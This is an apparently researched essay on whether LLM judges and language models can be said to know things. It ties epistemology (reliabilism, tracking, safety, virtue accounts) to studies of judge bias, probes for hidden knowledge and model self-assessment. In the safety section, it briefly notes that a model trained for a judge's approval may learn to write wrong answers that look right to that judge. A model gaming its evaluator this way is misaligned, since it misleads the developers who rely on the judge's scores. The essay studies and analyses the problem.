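Other 2026 studies also found that judges perform much worse without a reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to approve wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85 per cent of decisions in some settings, and the changes generally brought the judges closer to human annotators. The tendency to approve wrong answers matters when judges are used in training, because it rewards mistakes.

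*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests a judge under three conditions on the same 500 pairs, measuring balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect responses). The judge scored 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, since a correct response repeats it. The paper also found that a reference does harm when many outputs are acceptable, because it leads the judge to object to correct sentences.

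*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 responses, using computed answers about solar cells to check their verdicts. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, agreed with the correct label 88.4 per cent of the time when it had the answer key. Without the key, neither it nor an 8-billion-parameter model could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones, though larger models may do better.

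A judge with a good reference has justification on either account, because it has a reason in the prompt and a reliable way of using it. But much of that justification comes from the source of the reference, which has to be trustworthy. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, and found that 15 contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

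References can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that used references wrongly accepted only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. Such a judge's "correct" is more reliable than its "incorrect", so a reliabilist would have to assess the two verdicts separately as well.

### A different question to the same judge

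Reliability also depends on what the model is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies explanations that language models write for people whose requests a rule system has denied. In one example, a family is refused public housing because its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which alone would disqualify it. The explanation is true but mentions only the assets, so a family that reduces its assets and reapplies will be refused again.

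Arunkumar counts an explanation as valid if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision. The rules are exact, so a program can check this. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models on scales from 1 to 5. The questions included whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness question | AUROC, question about acting on it |
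|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Both AUROC columns measure how well the ratings separate valid explanations from invalid ones. The low figures for correctness don't by themselves show that the judges made mistakes. The explanation about the family's assets gives a true reason, so a judge asked about truth should rate it highly, even though it is invalid.

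More damagingly, the correctness ratings barely separated explanations that named an actual ground for the denial from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. Between 74 and 97 per cent of explanations did name one, depending on the model that wrote them. A judge that approved everything would therefore be right most of the time, and its approvals would count as justified under simple reliabilism. This seems wrong, because such a judge can't tell a true explanation from a false one. Goldman himself made the ability to discriminate central to his account of perceptual knowledge.

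GPT-6 Luna could work out what would happen if the family reduced its assets, since it did so when asked, but the question about correctness didn't prompt it to use that ability. Whether it was reliable "at judging explanations" has no single answer, which is the generality problem again.

### The developer's justification

The developer who relies on a judge's scores also needs justification, separate from the judge's. A judge might be excellent at chemistry while its developer, who has never tested it, has no good reason to trust it. Conversely, a developer can learn a lot from a judge that knows little.

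The solar-cell study shows how. With the answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 83.4 per cent of correct responses and 10.3 per cent of wrong ones, and by its verdicts 25.2 per cent of all responses were correct. If t and f are the two acceptance rates and q is the share it approved, the true share is

(q − f) / (t − f) = (0.252 − 0.103) / (0.834 − 0.103) ≈ 0.20.

So about 20 per cent were correct. A developer who knows the two error rates can calculate this figure without knowing which verdicts are wrong. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most developers instead treat verdicts as true or apply rough fixes. The paper builds the error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. This matters because rates measured on easy questions would give the wrong correction on hard ones.

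Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that developers should report a judge as a measuring instrument. Their proposed datasheet includes what the judge returns when there is nothing to measure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend correcting agreement for chance, swapping the order of answers, repeating the test and using at least two sets of questions. They tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, the best judge by κ, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human choices 84.9 per cent of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, so a developer who saw only the MT-Bench result would have been badly misled.

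Agreement between several judges is weaker support for a verdict when they tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors by a specialised grading model on health questions. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Panels can still help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did.

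The labels that developers test against can also be at fault. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only the surface form of answers, such as their length and formatting. These predictors reproduced between 55 and 67 per cent of the labels in five public test sets. In one set, RewardBench, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7 per cent of pairs. A judge can therefore get part of its score on such a set by following a rule unrelated to quality. The developer's confidence in the judge may then be justified by the usual standards but still rest on a coincidence.

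### A judge that is right by luck

The same can happen to the judge. Suppose a judge grades answers where the longer one is correct 90 per cent of the time, because people who know a subject tend to add detail. The judge is told this in the prompt and picks the longer answer. Given "Canberra, the seat of the federal parliament since 1927" and "Sydney", it picks Canberra.

Suppose also that the writer of the Canberra answer was guessing, and added the detail from a half-remembered quiz to look well informed. The judge correctly believes that the answer is right. A reliabilist can call this belief justified because the process is right nine times in ten, and an internalist can call it justified because the judge has a good reason in its prompt. Yet the judge doesn't seem to know that the answer is correct. Length is a good sign because people usually write more when they know the subject, but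 this writer was bluffing. Smith was right about the ten coins in a similar way, because of a fact unrelated to his evidence.

The example needs the bluff because, without it, someone could say that length was simply decent evidence, like a symptom that indicates a disease in 90 per cent of patients. Many philosophers would still deny that the judge has knowledge, as they deny that a person knows their lottery ticket has lost merely because the odds are long, but that is a separate dispute. If length had not been a good guide in this setting, the judge would have made a lucky guess, which the justification condition already excludes.

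### Tracking the correct answer

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge has to track the truth. On his account, someone knows P by a certain method if P is true, they believe P by that method, and two further conditions hold:

1. If P were false, they would not believe P by that method.
2. If P were true in slightly different circumstances, they would still believe it by that method.

Philosophers call these sensitivity and adherence. It is hard to test whether a judge's belief that Canberra is the capital is sensitive, because a researcher can't change which city is the capital. The judge's verdict is easier to test because it is about an answer, which a researcher can rewrite. Replacing one city with the other makes "the first answer is correct" false.

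Suppose the long Canberra answer comes first and the short Sydney answer second. Three simple judges all prefer Canberra, one because of the fact, one because of the length and one because it always picks the first answer. Three changes tell them apart:

| Change | Goes by the capital | Goes by length | Goes by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the city names and keep everything else | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
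| Pad the Sydney answer until it is longer | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Swap the order of the answers | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |

The first change tests sensitivity, because the long answer is now wrong and the judge should stop choosing it. The other two test adherence, because the correct answer is still correct and the judge should keep choosing it.

Researchers have mostly run tests of the second kind. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured order bias as the distance between 50 per cent and the share of verdicts for the first answer. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Yet the Qwen judge was almost perfectly consistent when it saw the same pair in the same order again, with a repeat reliability of 0.992. It repeated its mistakes, so consistency alone is poor evidence of knowledge.

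Reversals in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average near zero, so it helps to count them directly. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9 per cent of MT-Bench pairs and 17 per cent of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. Norman and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these judges might do better in ordinary use.

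Answer length seems to matter much less to judges than it used to. For all 21 judges, the correlation between a difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This was measured with only one prompt and one set of questions, and a correlation can't show how a judge would respond if someone padded a particular wrong answer.

Judges also tend to favour their own writing. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, models wrongly approved their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, especially with no reference or with one they had written. An expert's reference reduced the gap. Some of this may not be favouritism, since the same error that leads a model to name Sydney as Australia's capital will also lead it to approve that answer. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge,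 and familiar wording is no more likely to be true.

Sensitivity has had less attention. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested both conditions in four domains, using seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some of their edits to the claims changed only the format, tone or order of clauses. Others made a claim broader, for example by replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins", or more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people checked which edits made a sentence claim too much.

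The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the content edits. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5 per cent of verdicts, while making a claim more confident by deleting a hedge changed only 21.0 per cent. A judge that gave the same verdict to everything would pass the style test perfectly, so the researchers insist on reporting the style and content results together.

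These figures probably understate how well judges would do on the Canberra answer, because exchanging two cities is a more obvious change than deleting "may". The researchers also turned graded scores into verdicts using cut-offs that kept every judge steady under at least 90 per cent of style edits, and steadier verdicts are usually less responsive to changes that matter. The final set of style edits excluded padding because the human checkers disagreed about whether extra words changed a claim. Still, a judge that misses two-thirds of the changes it should detect is not tracking this property well, even if its verdicts are stable.

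### Safety

Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. Ernest Sosa gives the example of someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. They surely know this, even though they would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down. Similarly, a judge might know that an answer is correct even though an expert forger could have fooled it with a wrong one.

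Sosa and others prefer a condition called safety, which a belief meets if it could not easily have been false. Sensitivity depends on what the judge would do if the answer were wrong, whereas safety depends on whether the judge is right in the nearby cases where it approves. To test for safety, researchers would vary whatever could easily have been different, such as the order, the wording or the random choice of tokens, and count how many of the resulting approvals are mistaken.

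The sensitivity and safety conditions can give very different results. Qwen3-14B, working from its solar-cell answer key, rejected nearly 90 per cent of wrong responses, which suggests good sensitivity. But only about 20 per cent of all responses were correct, so about a third of its approvals were wrong. If we treat the other responses in the batch as nearby cases, which is only an approximation, its approvals were not safe. At the same error rates, the judge's approvals would be much safer if it graded a better model.

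Training a model to win a judge's approval can also make the judge's verdicts less safe over time, because the model may learn to write wrong answers that look right to that judge. A judge that correctly approves one of the model's answers is then like the driver in Goldman's well-known example, who looks at the one real barn in a county full of painted barn fronts. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but could easily have been looking at a fake.

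In mathematics, asking whether a belief could easily have been false doesn't rule out lucky guesses. The product of 347 and 28 is necessarily 9,716, so even a guess that it is 9,716 could not have been false. Philosophers therefore usually ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something similar. We can test a judge this way by changing the numbers in the question, since a judge that had guessed would soon approve a wrong product.

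### Success through competence

Tracking and safety concern what would happen in other cases, while virtue epistemologists such as Sosa look at why the believer succeeded in this one. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, and he explains aptness by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target through skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back on target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

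A judge could fail in the same way. If it adds up a bill wrongly, misreads the candidate's total and finds that the two match, it may approve a correct answer only because its two errors cancelled. The judge that goes by length has a real ability to tell which text is longer, but it isn't using an ability to recognise Australia's capital, so on this account it doesn't know that the answer is correct. A judge in the position of the driver who looks at the one real barn might know, since it uses the right ability and gets the right result. Sosa accepts that the driver knows in a basic sense, though defenders of safety disagree.

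The link between a model's ability to answer questions and its ability to grade answers is some evidence that its correct verdicts are apt, meaning that competence produced them. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested one judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, on several subjects. It solved 73 per cent of the graduate science questions and separated correct from incorrect answers to them with an AUROC of 0.76. In research mathematics it solved 8 per cent, though this may understate its ability because it often ran out of space before answering, and its AUROC was 0.31, worse than chance. It would be odd for good verdicts to disappear along with competence at the subject if that competence weren't producing them. But a pattern across hundreds of verdicts can't show that competence produced any particular one, and even a strong judge will sometimes be right because an answer sounded familiar.

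A judge with a reference answer raises an old problem for the virtue account. Jennifer Lackey describes a visitor to Chicago who asks the first passer-by for directions to a building and gets good ones. The visitor seems to learn where the building is, although nearly all the credit belongs to the passer-by. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, an expert's reference answer raised its κ from 0.30 to 0.83. Most of the credit for those verdicts belongs to the expert, although GPT-4o had to recognise that two long answers agreed.

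Virtue epistemologists often reply that the visitor deserves some credit for telling a sensible informant from an unreliable one. Judges that resisted wrong answer keys may have exercised the same kind of competence, even though resisting made them fail the task. A judge that accepts whatever key it is given can still know, through its own competence, that an answer matches the key.

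## Operational definitions and knowledge measured by ranking answers

Philosophers can say that knowledge requires belief without saying how to measure belief in a neural network. Researchers who want to find out which facts a model knows need a definition they can test, and the definition they choose can determine the result.

### Five definitions for language models

Machine-learning researchers have often said that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But the same model might write "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when someone rewords the sentence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) sought a less arbitrary definition by translating five definitions from epistemology into conditions that a language model could meet.

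| Definition | A model knows that p if | Philosopher they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent true belief | p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Crispin Sartwell |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and someone can obtain a rationale for p from the model or from its workings | Robert Nozick |
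| Knowledge as primitive | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Timothy Williamson |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only the aim of truth led it to do so | Linda Zagzebski |
| Correct prediction | The model probably has consistent true belief in p and in the relevant claims that believing p leads it to believe | J. L. Austin |

To believe p, here, is to give p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as Canberra compared with Sydney and Melbourne.

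Nobody could meet the consistency definition if we took it literally. In classical logic, any claim implies every theorem of mathematics, so a person would have to believe them all to know the capital of Australia. In practice, Fierro and colleagues suggest testing a sample of the consequences. The prediction definition is easier to meet because it covers only relevant consequences and allows the model to miss a few.

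Some of the names in the last column are doubtful. Sartwell and Zagzebski defended roughly these views, but Nozick did not define knowledge as justified true belief. His conditions require a belief to track the truth but do not require it to be justified. This matters for judges because one that prints only a digit could track the truth perfectly and still have no rationale to offer. Fierro and colleagues also write that Gettier was challenging Nozick's definition, although Gettier's paper came out 18 years before Nozick's account.

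Williamson holds that we can't break knowledge down into belief plus other ingredients, but he also insists that people can know only what is true. Fierro and colleagues call his view relativist and give their version no truth condition. The link to Austin also seems loose. His essay "Other Minds" is best known for comparing saying "I know" with making a promise, which is quite different from defining knowledge by successful predictions. The definitions can still be useful under other names.

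### Whether Llama 3 knows that platypuses are mammals

Fierro and colleagues tested the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. When asked directly, the model answered that they are. It also answered that platypuses have fur, which is consistent with that. But it answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore fails the consistency definition.

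The model meets the justification definition. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it wrote that mammals are warm-blooded, have fur and produce milk, that platypuses share these traits, and that they belong to a group of egg-laying mammals. According to Fierro and colleagues, the model also meets the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" gives the right answer for nearly all mammals.

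They don't show whether the model has knowledge under the other two definitions. If the knowledge bank contains whatever the model outputs, the model knows that platypuses are mammals, but it also "knows" that mammals don't lay eggs, which is false. The virtue definition would require something like tracing the belief to reliable training data and showing that the model could tell the data was reliable.

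Under these definitions, the model has justified true belief but not true belief. This would be impossible on the classical analysis, where justified true belief includes true belief. The result arises only because the consistency definition uses a much stricter notion of belief.

The contradiction may also be milder than it looks. People who say that birds fly are not denying that penguins are birds, and "mammals do not lay eggs" could be the same kind of generalisation. A better test would ask whether *any* mammal lays eggs. The justification is also weaker than Fierro and colleagues allow. In its explanation, the model wrongly wrote that a platypus's fur is not very visible, and it left live birth out of its definition of a mammal, although it had listed live birth as a key characteristic when asked what a mammal is.

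### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people on whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could have it in principle. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models have knowledge now | 11% | 34% |
| Models do not have knowledge now | 54% | 31% |
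| Models could have knowledge in principle | 24% | 55% |
| Models could not have knowledge in principle | 33% | 21% |

The rest were undecided, found the question too unclear, or thought it had no correct answer. They made up about a third of each group when the question was about present models, and 43 per cent of the philosophers when it was about what is possible in principle.

The groups also disagreed about how to define knowledge. On a scale from 1 to 5, 52 per cent of computer scientists gave the true-belief definition a 4 or 5, while 49 per cent of philosophers gave it a 1 or 2. Both groups rated the virtue definition best or joint best, and most people in both rejected the view that knowledge is primitive. Part of their disagreement about models could therefore be about the word "knowledge", but that can't explain all of it, because the two groups were fairly close on the justification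 and virtue definitions.

The survey is weak evidence of what either profession thinks. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and 11 per cent of the philosophers is about six people. Respondents saw short, informal versions of the definitions. The true-belief version left out the consistency requirement, and the prediction version contained the word "useful", which the researchers suspect misled people. Everyone answered in 2024 or earlier, about models much weaker than today's. The questions were also about language models in general, and someone could reasonably think a model knows the capital of Australia but not whether an essay is good.

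### Knowing as ranking the right answers first

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that is much easier to measure. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and use the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the question is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

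Suppose the question is the capital of Australia and a model gives these scores: "Canberra" 0.9, "Sydney" 0.6, "the city of Canberra" 0.5, "Melbourne" 0.3 and "Perth" 0.1. Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. "Canberra" scores higher than all three wrong answers, while "the city of Canberra" scores higher than "Melbourne" and "Perth" but lower than "Sydney". The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model has full knowledge of a fact only if K is 1 for every wording of the question.

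K is close to the AUROC, but it counts ties as failures. It also only compares answers to the same question with each other, so a judge can't raise it by recognising easy questions.

Gekhman and colleagues prefer ranking answers over checking a single one because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question or the method of picking tokens. One correct answer also doesn't show that the model recognises other correct ones. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

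The definition doesn't specify how to get the scores. External scoring uses only the model's token probabilities. One external score is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities and can be adjusted for length. Another is P(True), the probability the model gives to "correct" when it is shown the question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Gulati and Wunder use the same kind of calculation to get the probability that a judge gives a yes verdict.

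Internal scoring can use any of the model's intermediate computations. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from the model's hidden state after it processes the question and answer. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if internal scoring ranks answers better than every external method does.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters:

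| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

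K is 0.375 when answers are scored by the model's probability of generating them, 0.625 by P(True), and 1 by the probe. As a judge, this model would probably approve "BMW" as readily as "Volvo", even though its hidden state contains enough information to tell them apart.

### Answers that models rank first and never give

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which label a musician records for and which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model, with the correct answer in its prompt, labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed with human ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

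The probe gave a higher K than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher in relative terms than that of the best external method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, which means that the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

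For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

A probe that had learned only which answers the model is likely to give would rank an answer the model never gives near the bottom, so it could not produce this result. The actual probe also had not learned to spot answers from outside the model, because the model generated all of the probe's training examples.

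Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. The models answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly when they always picked the most probable next token. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. The figure would have been 32.0 per cent if the candidates had always included the correct answer.

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024; it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for correct answers among the tokens a model nearly chose. For example, a model might name Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. On questions drawn from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the correct answer for 17.2 per cent of questions, and one of its five most probable tokens matched it for 57.9 per cent.

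These figures surely overstate what the model knows. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Canada" would match "Canberra". In the paper's most direct test, Tao and colleagues blocked the response "unsure", which the models had often given, to see what they would answer instead. This gave much smaller gains. On the most popular DBpedia subjects, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 9.8 to 13.6 per cent. The largest gain for any model was 11.8 points.

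### Knowing as judging, and what the definition leaves out

Judges score candidate answers, and under the ranking definition, a judge that scores every correct answer above every wrong one knows the answer. This makes it unusually easy for judges to qualify as having knowledge, but it also means that knowledge can't explain their success. Under this definition, saying that a judge ranked Canberra above Sydney because it knew which was the capital means only that it ranked them correctly because it ranked them correctly.

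The definition has no justification condition either. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a K of 1 on any question where the correct answers are the longest. Adding candidates makes a perfect score by luck less likely. With one correct and one wrong answer, a random ranking is right half the time, but with two correct and three wrong, it gets all six pairs right only one time in ten. More candidates do not help if all the correct answers share a misleading cue. To rule that out, we would have to add something like the tracking or virtue conditions.

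Ranking answers correctly also does not require belief in the ordinary sense. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the answers perfectly but gave its top-ranked answer a probability of only 0.465, so it rated every answer as more likely to be wrong than right. A person in that position would have a best guess, which most philosophers would not call knowledge.

The result also depends on which wrong answers the researchers include. If we remove Sydney from the invented example, K rises from 0.83 to 1, though the model hasn't changed. Gekhman and colleagues note that if "Volvo" and "BMW engines" had been the only candidates in the bus example, all their methods would have ranked them similarly. Drawing wrong answers from the model is a sensible solution, because it produces mistakes the model is likely to make. But it gives each model a different test, so K is better for comparing ways of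 scoring one model than for comparing models.

They acknowledge that K also leaves out related facts. A model could have full knowledge that Paris is the capital of France without any sign that it knows Paris is in France. Llama 3 could presumably rank "mammal" above "bird" and "reptile" for the platypus and get a K of 1 despite its answers about eggs.

The hardest objection to answer is that the probe may supply some of the knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, and the model never had access to those labels in ordinary use. But the specific facts must come from the model. The probe can't have memorised the test answers, because the researchers kept the test questions out of its training data. It also has only one weight for each of the few thousand numbers in a hidden state, which is not enough to store facts such as who married whom.

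But the training may have taught the probe which of the model's many signals to trust. Knowing that is part of knowing the answer, so some of the knowledge may come from the probe's training rather than from the model. There is also no evidence here that the model uses the distinction the probe found, which Herrmann and Levinstein would require before calling it a belief. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, likewise found that hidden states contain more information about truthfulness than researchers had recognised. For both results, it seems more accurate to say that the model contains the information than that it knows it. The probe also needs correct labels, though methods that don't use them may pick up a character's opinion instead.

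### Whether models know what they know

An internalist might want a judge to have some information about its own reliability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic had such information.

They first tested calibration. If a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them are correct. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can evidently pick the best answer on a list without being able to tell whether any of the answers is correct. This is another reason to doubt that ranking is enough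 for knowledge, and it suggests that a judge that compares answers well may still grade single answers badly.

Kadavath and colleagues then had models answer questions and asked them for P(True) on their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above one half were much more likely to be correct than the models' answers overall. Models' own answers were harder for them to assess than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near one half. Showing a model five of its answers before asking about one of them improved its assessments.

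They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each question they drew 30 answers, and if 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86. For a model trained only on trivia, the AUROC was 0.61 when the task was to predict the last word of a story passage. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source, as it should, because the model could then answer more questions.

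P(IK) measures expected success, which is not quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even though it is only guessing.

A model could also predict its successes by recognising hard questions, without any access to its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Later results give less support for self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict which answers were correct, and Qwen did better on Llama's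 answers than Llama did. Being the stronger model apparently mattered more than having written the answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest why any special self-knowledge in models is hard to detect. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's hidden states generally did about as well as probes that read the model's own. But on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, any two models were either both right or both wrong, so signs of one model's success also predicted the other's. On questions where the models differed, probes that read the model's own hidden states did about 5 per cent better for facts but no better for mathematics.

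This fits the idea that recalling a fact leaves a trace specific to the model, while any model that reads a mathematics problem can detect its difficulty. It also suggests a control for the ranking experiments, which is to test whether a probe on one model's hidden states can rank answers equally well for another model. If it can, its success would be weak evidence of what the second model knows.

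A model's self-assessments can become less accurate when it learns new facts. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to seven models and then asked each whether it could answer particular questions. All seven answered more questions correctly than before, but six became worse at telling which questions they could answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while the AUROC of its self-assessments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. After further training on self-assessment, its AUROC rose to 0.79 and it retained nearly all the new facts. The model didn't need accurate self-assessment to give correct answers, just as people can know things without knowing that they know them.

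Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting this, except in Anthropic's Claude family. Developers deciding how far to trust a judge should therefore test it rather than rely only on its self-assessment.

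### Giving an answer and then rejecting it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how common such inconsistency was. For some tasks, they asked the model for a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, then checked whether it could tell which was which, because a model that approved everything would otherwise appear consistent. GPT-4 was consistent 76 per cent of the time on average, 95 per cent on quiz questions and 76 per cent on arithmetic.

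An inconsistency between a model's answer and its verdict doesn't show where the error occurred, since the model may have failed to write the wrong answer it was asked for. Consistency doesn't show knowledge either, because a model could name Sydney as Australia's capital and then approve that answer. Still, answers and verdicts seem more likely to be correct when they agree. When Li and colleagues trained a smaller model only on cases where its answers and verdicts agreed, both became more accurate, without anyone supplying correct answers.

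*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that such cases are typical, and that models can produce impressive work without understanding it equally well. Its experiments on language and images mostly supported this, though results varied by task. More recent work has mostly found the opposite mismatch. *UQ* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their ability to check answers to hard questions improves faster than their ability to produce them.

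Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap arises for simple facts. They trained eight models on sentences about invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it. When training moved on to other material, their ability to name the cure declined faster than their ability to recognise it.

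The same gap appears in much larger models. GPT 5.4 was right 50 per cent of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked whether a proposed score was correct, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose Alice gives the correct score, Bob gives a wrong one, and the model assesses each claim independently. It accepts only Alice's score 0.80 × 0.88 = 70 per cent of the time and only Bob's 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4 per cent of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

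This is better than Chen, Wei and colleagues' formula predicts. Under their assumptions, a judge that can answer half the questions should approve only about half the correct answers. Recognising a fact seems to be one of the shortcuts the formula leaves out, although the result depends partly on how implausible the wrong scores were.

We often say that people know things they can recognise but not recall. Someone who can't think of a former teacher's name but picks it out of a list will say they knew it all along. By that standard, a model may know more when it judges answers than when it produces them, and here the ranking definition fits ordinary usage well.

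A model may also be unlikely to generate a correct answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) observes that a question can have several correct answers, and that a model is more likely to give some than others. "The city of Canberra" is as correct as "Canberra", but few people would phrase it that way. The paper proposes correcting for this by subtracting how likely the model is to give the same answer when asked for an *incorrect* one. Common phrasing makes an answer more likely under both prompts, but being correct should make it more likely mainly when the model is asked for a correct answer.

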